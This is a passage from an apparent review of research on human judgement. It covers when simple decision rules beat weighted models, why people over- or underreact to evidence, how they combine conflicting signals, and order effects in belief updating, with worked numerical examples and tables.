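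Several of the simple rules did well in these simulations, though how well depended on the task, including how strongly the cues correlated and whether some options were worse than others in every respect. In an earlier simulation, Thorngate (1980) found that the more successful rules picked the best of two to four options at least 75% of the time. But neither set of simulations could have shown a simple rule beating full weighting, because the best option in both was by definition the one with the highest weighted sum.

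The evidence that people switch rules as the load grows is mixed. In a 2000 study of investment decisions, Swain and Haka found that people with more information searched a smaller share of it and less uniformly. People also seemed to shift from comparing all the projects on one attribute to reading about one project at a time. Swain and Haka took this shift as a move towards satisficing, but the result depended on how they measured search. Some cues have a curved relationship to the answer, such as a ratio that is healthiest in the middle of its range. In *Information integration in multiple-cue judgments*, Slovic and Brehmer tested whether people under strain simplify by treating the curve as a straight line, but three experiments did not support this idea.

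More recently, *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* sorted people by the rule that best fitted their choices about political candidates, immigration and climate policy. People were slightly more likely to use take-the-best when they rated a topic as less complex, which is the opposite of what we would expect if complexity drives people to simplify. The relationship was significant in only 4 of 12 tests, before correcting for the number of tests, so it's weak evidence against the idea that people simplify to save effort. The choices were also matters of preference, so a person may have looked at one attribute because nothing else mattered to them.

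### Why ignoring information can improve accuracy

The argument for ignoring information is that nobody knows the exact likelihood ratios. People and regressions both have to estimate weights from past cases, and the estimates are poor when there are few cases.

Leaving out a cue that is uncorrelated with the others adds the square of its true weight to the average squared error of prediction, while including it adds the square of the typical error in its estimated weight. Predictions are therefore more accurate on average without the cue if its true weight is smaller than the standard error. For example, if ten cues together explain 40% of the variation in an outcome, the standard error of each weight is about 0.09 with 90 past cases, so including a cue with a true weight of 0.05 makes predictions less accurate. With 600 cases, the standard error is about 0.03, and including the cue makes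 them more accurate.

Equal weights avoid this problem because they don't have to be estimated. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) compared them with human judges, regression, and random weights. The study used 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, with every cue scaled so that higher values predicted a higher outcome. The figures below are average correlations with the actual outcome, and those for regression come from cases not used to fit it.

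| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

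Equal weights did better than the judges in all five rows, and random weights did better in every row except the last, where they tied. The judges and formulas had only the same coded scores, so the comparison leaves out anything the judges could have learned from meeting a patient or applicant. Someone still had to decide which cues to include and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, a job that Dawes thought people should keep.

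Using the wrong weights reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Dawes gives the example of four uncorrelated cues, two of which should get twice the weight of the others. A judge who doubles the wrong two still makes predictions that correlate 0.80 with the best possible ones. Equal weights would raise that correlation to 0.95. In the lens model, this means that a judge using equal weights would lose only 5% of the accuracy that the cues allow.

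Estimation error in a small sample can easily outweigh the benefit of regression. Suppose ten uncorrelated cues together explain 40% of the outcome, and five of them deserve twice the weight of the rest. The best possible correlation is 0.63, and equal weights reach 0.60. A regression fitted to 90 cases would reach about 0.58, and it would need roughly 150 cases to overtake equal weights. In the Illinois data, which had ten cues and 90 students, equal weights reached 0.60 and regression 0.57. (I chose the 40% for convenience, so the close match is partly luck.) Regression was clearly better only for psychosis, where the data came from a pool of roughly 1,200 patients.

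Take-the-best is a stronger test than equal weighting of the claim that less information can be better, because it discards most of the signals instead of using them all. Hogarth reports that in tests by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues in the 1990s, take-the-best generally predicted new cases better than both equal weighting and regression, while using only a fraction of the information. It outperformed regression for the same reason, which is that the order of the signals is easier to estimate than their exact weights.

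Old information can also mislead because the world has changed. In 1979 Makridakis and Hibon tried 22 forecasting methods on 111 business and economic time series. Hogarth recounts that a simple method, which adjusted for the seasons and relied mostly on the last few observations, predicted better than many sophisticated methods that had fitted the past more closely.

### Judging by recognition alone

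The most extreme version of the claim is that knowing less can improve a person's judgement. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio was the larger city. Only 62% of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, compared with all the Germans. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's explanation is that about half the Germans had never heard of San Antonio and picked the city they recognised. Recognition is a useful cue because people tend to hear of large foreign cities first, but the Americans recognised both cities, so they couldn't use it.

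People who recognise fewer options can judge more accurately if recognition is a better guide than their further knowledge. Suppose a student is shown pairs drawn from 22 cities and asked which city is larger. When the student recognises only one of the two, the recognised city is larger 80% of the time. When the student recognises both, further knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time. A student who recognises all 22 cities can never use recognition and scores 60%. A student who recognises only 11 can use it in just over half of the pairs and scores 68% overall, even though they have to guess when they recognise neither city.

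The San Diego result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Germans who had heard of both cities also all answered correctly, and recognition can't explain their answers. In a broader quiz of 100 pairs, American students were only slightly more accurate about German cities than about American ones.

Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011), in *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, compared Turkish and British students' predictions for 32 English football matches. The Turkish students, who knew almost nothing about English football, picked 62.5% of the winners, against 65.6% for the British students, who followed it. When only one of the two teams was at all familiar to the Turkish students, they chose it in 627 of 662 cases. For these matches, recognition was nearly as accurate as knowledge of English football.

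Goldstein and Gigerenzer had also claimed that when someone recognises only one of two options, no other information can reverse the choice. Ayton and colleagues gave the Turkish students the half-time scores for 19 of the matches. When the score favoured the familiar team, the students always chose that team. When it favoured the unfamiliar team, they chose the familiar one in only 25 of 42 cases, so they evidently did use the conflicting signal. The half-time scores did not make them more accurate. They got 60% right with the scores, although these forecasts covered fewer matches than their first ones.

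Gigerenzer and Goldstein replied to such findings in 2011 that their rule applies to information people retrieve from memory, not to information an experimenter supplies. Pachur, Bröder and Marewski had objected similarly in 2008 to studies that taught participants the cues in the laboratory. The reply narrows the claim considerably, because analysts mostly work from information that others give them. It also counts against Goldstein and Gigerenzer's own 2002 test, in which they taught participants that cities with a football team tend to be larger and found that this rarely changed participants' choices.

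### When fuller weighting wins

Later work has largely studied when simple rules outperform more complex ones, rather than whether they can. According to Hogarth, this depends on the cues' true weights, how much data there is for estimating those weights, how redundant the cues are, how much error there is in the environment, and how much different mistakes matter.

Redundancy matters most for rules that stop early. A judge who uses only one of the ten moderately correlated cues from the earlier calculation loses more than a third of the achievable correlation. With the five cues that correlated 0.8 with one another, the loss is less than a tenth, so reading the other four adds little. Giving each cue its own weight therefore helps most when the cues carry separate information, none of them dominates, and there are many past cases to learn from. Even then, the gain over equal weights may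 be small, because equal weights also use all the cues.

Between these extremes, simple rules work fairly well. Hogarth and Karelaia found that take-the-best and a related elimination rule were effective for choices among two to five options with three to five cues, even over a wide range of weights where later cues could together outweigh the first. But with forty cues, the analyst may not know which one to look at first.

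These results apply when people use the rules correctly and check the cues in a sensible order. An overloaded person may skip the evidence that matters most. If the analyst comparing the two firms opens the order book first and stops there, they will choose the toy maker, whatever the cash figures show.

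## How much weight each signal gets

After noticing a signal, a judge has to decide how far to change their mind. Researchers have found many cases of both underreaction, where people change a belief by less than the evidence warrants, and overreaction, where they change it by more.

In the usual laboratory test, participants learn what two bags or decks contain, see one item from one of them, and estimate the probability that it came from each. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed these experiments and found that participants mostly underreacted to the evidence. In a 2022 review of survey evidence, by contrast, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer concluded that professional forecasters, managers, consumers and investors tend to overreact to news, except when forecasting short-term interest rates.

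Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave the same participants the same signals and asked two questions, to rule out the possibility that the difference comes from the people or the situations they face. Each participant saw one month's share price growth for a firm that was either good, with average growth of 100, or bad, with average growth of 0. They estimated the probability that the firm was good and, in another part of the experiment, forecast its growth next month. The two answers should match, because a 70% chance of a good firm implies expected growth of 70. Yet 61% of the probability estimates underreacted and 24% overreacted, while 40% of the forecasts underreacted and 54% overreacted.

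In 30% of the probability estimates, participants left their estimate unchanged. In 20% of the forecasts they answered 100 or 0, as if they were certain which kind of firm it was, and in another 12% they repeated the growth figure they had just seen. Showing them their own probability estimates while they made the forecasts hardly narrowed the gap. So the direction of the error depends partly on the question, but people also switch between underreaction and overreaction when the question stays the same.

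### Shading towards a middle value

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) explains this switch by the strength of the signal. People usually know which way a signal should move their judgement, but not how far. The analyst knows that falling orders are bad for the furniture maker, but has only a rough idea of how bad. It is sensible to adjust that rough estimate towards the strength of an ordinary signal, which would be a sensible guess with no estimate at all. As a result, people on average give weak signals too much weight and strong ones too little.

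Strength (S) here is the size of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, whichever way the signal points. In the version of the model that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data, the average strength that people perceive is:

perceived strength = k × S^β

The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well people tell strong signals from weak ones. When β is 1, perceived strength is proportional to true strength, and when β is 0, every signal gets the same weight. The constant k sets the overall level of perceived strength. In the first experiment, k was 0.88 and β was 0.76. The table applies these values to one weak and one strong signal, starting from even odds.

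| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| True likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 9 |
| True strength | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| Perceived strength | 0.15 | 1.60 |
| Likelihood ratio the person acts on | 1.16 | 5.0 |
| Correct probability | 52.4% | 90% |
| Predicted answer | 53.7% | 83% |

The person gives the weak signal about one and a half times its proper weight, but this moves the answer only about one percentage point too far. Underreacting to the strong signal moves it seven points too little. Overreaction to weak evidence therefore hardly matters when someone has a single signal, but it could matter a lot when they have forty.

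Shading is a reasonable response to one's own imprecision, because a person who took every rough estimate at face value would be right on average but make larger errors in individual cases. The model therefore holds only if people know that their estimates are rough and can tell whether news is good or bad. Someone who is overprecise, meaning too sure that their estimates are exact, would shade too little. Someone who can't tell good news from bad will shade towards leaving their judgement unchanged, which generally produces underreaction.

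### Cards, basketball and markets

In the first experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and estimated which deck it came from. The likelihood ratios ran from about 1.02 to 20. People overreacted to signals that matched their source less than 60% of the time, a range that earlier experiments with a single signal of this kind had never tested. They underreacted to signals that matched at least two-thirds of the time, as in the older studies. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice their actual strength, and the strongest as about two-thirds of theirs.

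When the two decks were identical, so that the card gave no information, 96% of participants stayed at exactly 50%, which shows they weren't changing their answers without a reason. The effect was larger in people whose weights varied more from question to question, and it shrank with practice. Both results fit the idea that the effect comes from rough estimates.

Augenblick and colleagues then asked 500 basketball fans to update a team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot, and compared their answers with those from a calculator based on past games. A shot late in the game is a much stronger signal than an early one. Fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it.

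In the fitted curves, overreaction turned into underreaction at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 for the cards and 1.2 for basketball. Card players would therefore give a signal with a ratio of 1.5 too much weight, while basketball fans would give it too little, so the numbers from one task can't be applied to another.

Testing the idea in real markets is harder because nobody knows the correct probabilities. Augenblick and colleagues compared how much beliefs move (the sum of their squared changes) with how much uncertainty falls. If someone's belief goes from 50% to 53% and back, it has moved, but the person is no less uncertain. This can happen to someone who updates correctly, but over many events the movement in their beliefs must on average equal the fall in their uncertainty. More movement than that suggests overreaction.

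The researchers applied this to betting prices from about 260,000 sporting events and to options on the S&P 500 share index with 955 expiry dates. News that arrives long before the outcome is usually weak, and news just before it is usually strong. In every market, prices moved too much early on and too little at some later stage. For options, the switch came about ten trading days before expiry. Price movement should increase by one unit for each additional unit by which uncertainty falls. It increased by 0.81 in basketball and 0.95 in ice hockey, with the other three sports in between, and by 0.73 for options after an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk.

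The market evidence is less direct than the experiments. Time left is only a stand-in for signal strength, a price is not one person's belief, and other errors, such as neglecting the starting odds, can also make beliefs move too much. But the market evidence does show the predicted pattern where people have real money at stake.

The theory doesn't specify what strength people treat as ordinary. In *Extreme Categories and Overreaction to News*, Kwon and Tang (2025) studied 24 categories of corporate news, including product launches and mergers, and found more overreaction in categories with more extreme outliers. Perhaps investors who remember a few spectacular launches expect any launch to matter.

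### When more answers are possible

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, vary the number of possible answers. In their model, a person facing several possibilities first concentrates on those that best fit the signal, meaning those that made it most likely. Imprecise calculation then pulls the result back towards giving every possibility the same probability. With N possibilities that start out equally likely, the steps are:

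1. Raise the probability of the signal under each possibility to the power 1 + θ, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A larger θ means narrower attention.
2. Multiply each result by λ and add (1 − λ)/N. A smaller λ means less precise calculation.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good, with a 70% chance of rising in price each month, or bad, with a 30% chance. If the price rises in the first month, the correct probability that the asset is good is 70%. If we set θ to 2 and λ to 0.43 for illustration, narrowed attention raises the estimate to 93% and imprecision then lowers it to 68%, a slight underreaction.

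| Chance of a price rise | Correct probability of this type | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 12.9% |
| 40% | 16% | 15.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 18.3% |
| 60% | 24% | 23.4% |
| 70% | 28% | 30.4% |

With more than two types, the same person overreacts. Their estimate of the asset's chance of rising moves about 9% too far, whereas with two types it moved 8% too little. They give too much probability to the best-fitting and worst-fitting types and too little to those in between. Neither narrow attention nor imprecision alone would make both of those probabilities too high.

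The experiments, with 3,856 participants, showed this pattern. People mostly underreacted when there were two bags, but most overreacted when there were three, and overreaction kept growing up to eleven bags. After seeing the ball, participants looked overwhelmingly at the bag that fitted it best. When Ba and colleagues restricted participants' attention without changing the problem, overreaction increased.

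Complexity here means the number of distinct answers, not the number of signals, since each participant saw only one ball per problem. An older experiment by Phillips and Edwards used ten bags of only two kinds and still found underreaction. This suggests that the analyst could underreact to a report when judging whether the firm will fail, but overreact to the same report when judging where the firm will end up between collapse and record profits.

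### When strength depends on several features

A signal's strength can depend on more than one feature. If the furniture maker's monthly profit beats expectations, the right change to next month's forecast is roughly the size of the surprise multiplied by its persistence, the share that carries over. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes people as attending only partly to each feature and filling in the rest from what they are used to.

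Their estimates for forecasting give the true persistence a weight of 0.4, with the remaining 0.6 going to a default persistence of 0.9. The true size of the surprise gets a weight of 0.8. If the default surprise is $100,000 (an invented figure), the model gives these revisions:

| Persistence | Surprise | Correct revision | Predicted revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $50,000 | $45,000 | $54,000 |
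| 0.9 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $162,000 |
| 0.1 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| 0.1 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $104,000 |

When profits are as persistent as people expect, people overreact to the small surprise and underreact to the large one, as in the shading model. When profits are fleeting, they overreact to both. Their error is then larger in dollars for the large surprise, but smaller as a multiple of the correct revision. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, likewise conclude that neglecting one feature can make people too sensitive to another, so that they overreact to both weak and strong signals. Neglect can also strengthen the usual pattern. When only one feature varies, the less attention people pay to it, the more they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

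This may also help explain why forecasts and probability estimates err in opposite directions. High persistence makes a profit surprise more informative about next month's profit, but less informative about whether the firm is good or bad. Someone who assumes too much persistence will therefore overreact in the forecast and underreact in the probability estimate. Participants' default persistence was high in both tasks, at 0.9 for forecasts and 0.6 for probability estimates. They said that estimating probabilities reminded them of coin flips, and that forecasting reminded them of company profits.

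### Where the models disagree

When there are two equally likely answers, all three models can produce overreaction to a weak signal and underreaction to a strong one, so the first card experiment doesn't show which model is right. Two of the models make different predictions when there are more answers. If people only calculated imprecisely, they would give too little probability to the best-fitting answer, and Ba and colleagues show that this also holds for the more flexible kind of imprecision in the shading model. But their participants gave that answer too much probability. On their measure of fit, imprecision alone captured all the predictable variation in responses with two bags but only 36% of it in complex problems, where the two-stage model captured 92%.

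The models also make different predictions about weak signals that confirm what a person already believes. Suppose the analyst puts the firm's chance of survival at 80% and hears good news with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The correct answer is 86%. Shading, with the values from the card experiment, gives an estimate very slightly above that. In the model of Ba and colleagues, the pull towards equal probabilities can outweigh the news. With λ at 0.8 and no narrowing of attention, the estimate falls to 79% after the good news. Bad news of the same strength lowers it from 80% to 68%, when the correct answer is 73%.

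The evidence on this is mixed. Ba and colleagues found that people underreacted to expected signals and overreacted to surprising ones, and moved in the wrong direction nearly three times as often after expected signals as after surprising ones. In the basketball experiment, however, fans gave roughly the right weight to their earlier beliefs when signals were weak, which is hard to reconcile with a constant pull towards 50%. A second card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues also varied the starting odds, but by adding equally likely decks. A pull towards equal probabilities would not have changed those odds, so the experiment could not have detected it.

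Bastianello and Imas's account differs from the shading model on strong signals. The shading model predicts that people underreact to these on average, whatever makes them strong. In Bastianello and Imas's account, if people neglect a feature that matters, two equally strong signals can produce errors in opposite directions. The shading model can accommodate some of this, because Augenblick and colleagues also consider the case where everyone overlooks the same part of a signal. In that case, their prediction holds only on average across many signals of the same strength.

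### A judge with many weak signals

Suppose the analyst has one strong signal that the firm will fail, with a likelihood ratio of 9, and ten independent weak signals that it will survive, each with a ratio of 1.1. From even odds, the correct probability of failure is 78%. If the analyst adjusts each signal separately, using the values from the card experiment, and adds up the results, the answer is 53%. The estimate is too low because the analyst underreacts heavily to the strong signal and overreacts slightly to each weak one, so the weak signals almost cancel the strong one.

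There is reason to doubt that calculation because it is inferred from reactions to single cards. Participants in a study by Augenblick and colleagues reacted less to several cards than to one signal of the same total strength, and the reduction was about the same at every strength. So people may overweight one weak signal but underweight many of them together.

People may still collect many weak signals. In the same experiment, participants who could buy signals bought more weak ones and fewer strong ones than was justified by what the information was worth to them.

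Heavier loads could also make people worse at telling strong signals from weak ones. In one version of the shading model, β equals the share of a signal's relevant details that a person takes in. An analyst who absorbs three details out of four has a β of 0.75. If the reports grow to twelve details and the analyst still absorbs three, β falls to 0.25, and a decisive report gets little more weight than a trivial one. Nobody in these experiments faced a load like that, but β fell from 0.76 to 0.56 in a harder version of the card task, in which the two decks were not mirror images.

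Ba and colleagues' model suggests that load would increase overreaction if reading many signals uses up the attention needed to consider all the possible answers. Their test restricted attention while people judged a single signal, so the extension to many signals is untested. Both models also assume that people take in the signal. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that people may ignore very weak information, and an analyst who has forty reports to read by noon has good reason to ignore it.

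## How people combine signals that disagree

An analyst who has decided how much each signal matters still has to combine them into one judgement. This is hard even with two signals. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2026) gives an example. One per cent of newborns have a genetic trait. Of the babies who test positive on A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on B, 20% have it. The tests are independent, given whether a baby has the trait. How likely is a baby who tests positive on both to have the trait?

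The answer is 98.3%. To get it, work backwards from each percentage to a likelihood ratio. Before any test, the odds of the trait are 1 to 99. A positive result on test A raises them to 70 to 30, or 2.33, so its likelihood ratio is 2.33 × 99, or 231. A positive result on test B raises the odds to 20 to 80, or 0.25, so its ratio is 0.25 × 99, or about 25. Together, the two results raise the odds to 1/99 × 231 × 24.75, which is 57.75, or a probability of 98.3%. For a trait with frequency s and tests with predictive values φ₁ and φ₂, the general formula is:

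odds with both results = φ₁/(1 − φ₁) × φ₂/(1 − φ₂) × (1 − s)/s

Both test results are strong evidence for the trait, because 70% and 20% are both far above the 1% base rate. They seem to disagree because one figure is above 50% and the other is below it. Whether they conflict depends on how common the trait is. If 20% of all babies had it, a positive result on test B would not be evidence either way, and the combined probability would be 70%. If half of them had it, the result on test B would be evidence against the trait, and the combined probability would be 37%.

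### The rules people use

Piccione and Rubinstein gave students at New York University and the University of East Anglia versions of this question, describing the trait's frequency only as "a very small proportion". One version changed the predictive values to 80% and 60%. Another replaced the babies with undergraduates who might go on to graduate school, and the tests with courses they had taken. Between 91 and 97 students answered each version.

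| Rule | Answer for 70% and 20% | Babies, 70% and 20% | Babies, 80% and 60% | Students, 70% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two | 14% | 14% | 21% | 7% |
| Take the lower | 20% | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Average them | 45% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Take the higher | 70% | 14% | 15% | 20% |
| Multiply the chances of *not* having the trait, and subtract from 1 | 76% | 4% | 11% | 6% |
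| Roughly correct | 91% or more | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The last three columns show the share of students who gave each answer. The threshold for a roughly correct answer allows "very small" to mean anything up to 5%. In the version with 80% and 60%, this threshold was 98%.

Someone who multiplies the two figures concludes that a baby with two positive tests is less likely to have the trait than a baby with only one. Of the five rules, only the one that gives 76% treats the second positive test as adding to the evidence from the first. About a fifth of the students gave an answer above the higher figure, which was the right direction, but nearly all of their answers were still far too low.

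An answer of 45% could be a guess that happens to match a rule. To check this, Piccione and Rubinstein asked 92 other students about two babies at once, one with results of 70% and 20% and the other with 50% and 40%. About 60% of the students consistently applied one of four rules to both babies, and nobody got the right answers. The researchers did not pay students for accuracy, and they warn against treating these shares as estimates for the general population.

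### When averaging is right

Averaging works well when the signals are estimates of the same quantity. Suppose two colleagues independently value the furniture maker's stock at $10 million and $14 million. Each estimate has some random error, and the errors partly cancel in the average of $12 million. If the errors are equally large and unrelated, averaging reduces the typical error by about 30%.

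The same reasoning can apply to probabilities. If two analysts read the same file and put the chance of failure at 70% and 20%, they differ because at least one has misjudged the file, and 45% is a sensible compromise. If they read different files, each knows something the other doesn't, and the right answer may be higher or lower than both figures, as it is for the baby.

Advice usually falls somewhere between these cases, because advisers share some of their information. *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?* (Budescu and Yu, 2006) reports experiments in which people received forecasts from two or three advisers who had each seen several cues. It compares two accounts of how people combined the forecasts, one in which they averaged them and one in which they applied Bayes' theorem as if the advisers were independent given the answer. Piccione and Rubinstein cite the results as evidence that people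 tend to average. Averaging is less clearly a mistake here than with the two tests, since advisers who have seen the same cues partly repeat one another.

An average can also give too much weight to one stray estimate. If five colleagues forecast sales of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 20 million dollars, the average is 12 million, which is higher than four of the five forecasts. Dropping the outlier lowers the average to 10 million. This helps if the fifth colleague misread a column, but it is a bad mistake if only that colleague knows about a new contract. The analyst can't tell which is true from the numbers alone, so it makes sense to ask the fifth colleague for a reason before discounting the forecast.

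Averaging separate pieces of evidence can prevent a group from becoming confident. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of two jurors who initially believe there is a 10% chance that a defendant is guilty. Each receives an independent signal that is wrong one time in ten, and conviction requires both votes. One signal of guilt raises the chance to 50%, and two raise it to 90%. The jurors want to convict only if the chance is at least 89%, so two signals should be enough. But a juror who sees a signal of guilt, and assumes the other juror did too, gets only 50% by averaging what each signal implies, and so votes to acquit.

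Piccione and Rubinstein model a society in which each newcomer averages a private signal with the opinion of one existing member. If a signal is wrong one time in three, nobody's belief ever goes above 67% or below 33%, however many signals people receive in total. A third of the population remains on the wrong side of 50%, the same share as if everyone had relied on their own signal. If everyone used Bayes' theorem instead, a society that had learned the truth could stay certain of it. These results are theoretical, and Piccione and Rubinstein say they chose their models for simplicity, not realism.

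### A signal that breaks a streak

In the examples so far, people receive both signals at once, but often a signal arrives after others that all pointed the opposite way. *Can Agents Add and Subtract When Forming Beliefs?* (Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2021) tested how people respond to such a signal. The test relies on the fact that equally strong signals in opposite directions cancel out. People can apply this rule by counting, even if they don't know how to calculate a probability.

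Participants watched six price changes of an asset that was either good, with a 70% chance of rising each time, or bad, with a 30% chance. After each change they estimated the probability that the asset was good. One of the six changes went in the opposite direction from the other five.

When the asset was good, the last rise in a streak raised participants' estimates by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and the fall that followed lowered them by 13.7. Both changes should have been about 7.7 points. For bad assets, the corresponding changes were 6.0 and 14.3. So participants underreacted to the signal that continued a streak and overreacted to the one that broke it. They were therefore more confident after three rises than after four rises and a fall, though the two sequences are equally strong evidence.

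Participants overreacted to a contrary signal only when it interrupted a streak of at least two. When the price changed direction again, they reversed most of this overreaction. For good assets, their estimates fell by 15.6 points and then rose by 12.1. When signals alternated from the start, participants came close to the counting rule for bad assets but reacted too little to the contrary signal for good ones.

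The pattern remained when Kieren and colleagues let participants foresee the later outcomes, which counts against the explanation that people expected prices to reverse. In another version, people spent less time on each further confirming signal but more time on a contradictory one, especially after a long streak. The researchers conclude that people stop paying attention once their belief seems good enough, and that a contradiction makes them look again. The timing fits this explanation, but a surprise could also slow people down and sway them for reasons other than attention. The results exclude more than a quarter of the 2,061 people recruited, mainly because their estimates were too far from the correct ones.

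The same researchers then studied how share prices responded to earnings announcements by more than 1,400 American firms from 2009 to 2020. Prices reacted more strongly to a surprise when earlier ones had been in the opposite direction. After good news, prices kept drifting upwards, and they drifted more if the news repeated an earlier good surprise, so the gap between repeated and reversed surprises closed. This suggests that investors were underreacting to repeated good news more than overreacting to a change. After bad news, the gap was still there 60 days later. It is harder to call the larger reaction an error in this case, because a firm's first bad quarter after several good ones may be more informative than its third in a row, whereas the researchers had made every signal in the laboratory equally strong.

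### Why order matters

The order of independent signals shouldn't affect the final belief, but it often does. The most widely used explanation is the belief-adjustment model that Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992. In this model, people start from what they currently believe and adjust it for each new signal:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × s(xₖ)

Sₖ is the strength of belief after signal k, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term s(xₖ) is the person's rating of the signal, which is positive if it supports the claim and negative if it counts against it. The weight wₖ depends on how much room the belief has to move:

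- For a signal against the claim, wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁.
- For a signal in favour, wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁).

The constants α and β represent a person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) write in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that the more strongly a person believes something, the more bad news reduces the belief and the less good news increases it.

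Suppose the analyst initially gives the firm a 50% chance of survival, then hears one good report, rated +0.5, and one bad report, rated −0.5. Suppose also that α and β both equal 1.

| Order | Start | After the first report | After the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Bad, then good | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |

If the two reports are equally strong, the correct answer is 50% in both orders. The model instead produces a recency effect, in which the latest signal gets too much weight. When the good report comes first, it raises the belief, so the bad report then lowers it by more than it would have otherwise.

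With α and β at 1, the gap between the final beliefs from the two orders equals the product of the two ratings, regardless of the starting belief. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points, but with ratings of +0.2 and −0.2 it would be 4 points. Order therefore matters most when strong signals conflict, and makes no difference when all the signals point the same way. Someone who starts at 0 and hears two supporting signals rated 0.7 and 0.2 ends at 0.76 in either order, which is the 76% rule from the students' answers.

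*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions. When the evidence was inconsistent, participants showed recency effects, giving more weight to later items, and these effects were larger when the items were further apart in value. Training in the task did not remove the effect, and professional experience may not either. In Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts's *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, the order of information affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who were swayed instead by what the client wanted.

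The model also explains part of the results of the price experiment. With ratings of +0.2 and −0.2, it predicts that a person who sees three rises goes from 50% to 74%, gaining 6 points from the third. A fall then takes away 15 points, close to the average drop among participants. But another rise restores only 8 of those points, just over half, while participants recovered about three-quarters. People seem to be better at noticing that two opposite signals cancel out than the model predicts.

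### Together or one at a time

Recency effects depend on people receiving signals one after another. *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating* (Agranov and Reshidi, 2024) compared this with showing both signals at once. Participants estimated the probability that a project was a success, starting from even odds. In the easier case, they got good news from a signal that was right 80% of the time and bad news from one that was right 85% of the time. In the harder case, the figures were 85% and 95%. About 100 people took part in each version, each for 20 rounds.

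| What participants saw | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals together | 42% | 33% |
| More accurate signal first | 61% | 64% |
| Less accurate signal first | 32% | 25% |
| **Correct answer** | **41%** | **23%** |

The figures are participants' average estimates of the probability that the project was a success. When participants saw the more accurate signal first, they ended up believing the less accurate one. Forgetting can't explain this, since they had just given an estimate based on the first signal and it was still on the screen.

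The belief-adjustment model predicts the direction of these effects but exaggerates their size. Participants' estimates after one signal were mostly correct, so the ratings can be calculated from the signals' accuracy. An 80% signal moves an estimate from 50% to 80%, which requires a rating of 0.6, and the ratings for 85% and 95% signals are 0.7 and 0.9. The model therefore predicts gaps between the two orders of 42 points in the easier case and 63 in the harder one, but the actual gaps were 29 and 39.

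When participants saw both signals at once, they did better than they would have by averaging what the two signals imply, which gives 47.5% in the easier case and 45% in the harder one. Their mean estimate was almost exactly right in the easier case but 10 points too high in the harder one. Agranov and Reshidi attribute this error to the large effect that small differences in accuracy can have. With accuracies of 85% and 80%, the likelihood ratios are 5.7 and 4, so the signals nearly cancel and the correct estimate is 41%. With accuracies of 97% and 92%, the gap is still five points, but the ratios are 32 and 11.5, so the correct estimate is 26%. Over six pairs of accuracies, participants' average error grew by about 1.6 points for each extra point of difference between the two accuracies, and by about half a point for each extra point in their level.

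Agranov and Reshidi also gave some participants the more accurate signal in the form of starting odds, as in the classic problems about cabs and diseases. In the easier case, these participants answered 64% on average, which was not statistically different from the 61% average among those who saw the same information as a first signal. People's neglect of starting odds may therefore be largely an order effect. They use the odds correctly when they can see them alongside the other evidence, at least if the calculation isn't too hard.

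In the harder case, participants came closest to the right answer when they saw the less accurate signal first. They gave the more accurate signal less weight than its accuracy justified, but they also gave it extra weight because it came last, and the two errors offset each other. This finding is of limited use to analysts, who would need to know which report was more accurate before deciding which to read first.

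### Going back to the evidence

Someone who updates correctly can discard old signals because their current belief already includes all the information from them. Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, asked whether people want to rely on their current beliefs in this way. Participants saw balls drawn from one of two bags and estimated which bag it was. Later they had to take a new draw into account, and they chose whether to start from their earlier estimate or see the original evidence again.

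Of the 427 people who expected a new draw, 68% chose to see the evidence again. In a separate group who knew there would be no new draw, 60% did so. Many people in the first group didn't have a strong preference. When offered five cents to switch, only 30% insisted on the old evidence and 13% on their own estimate.

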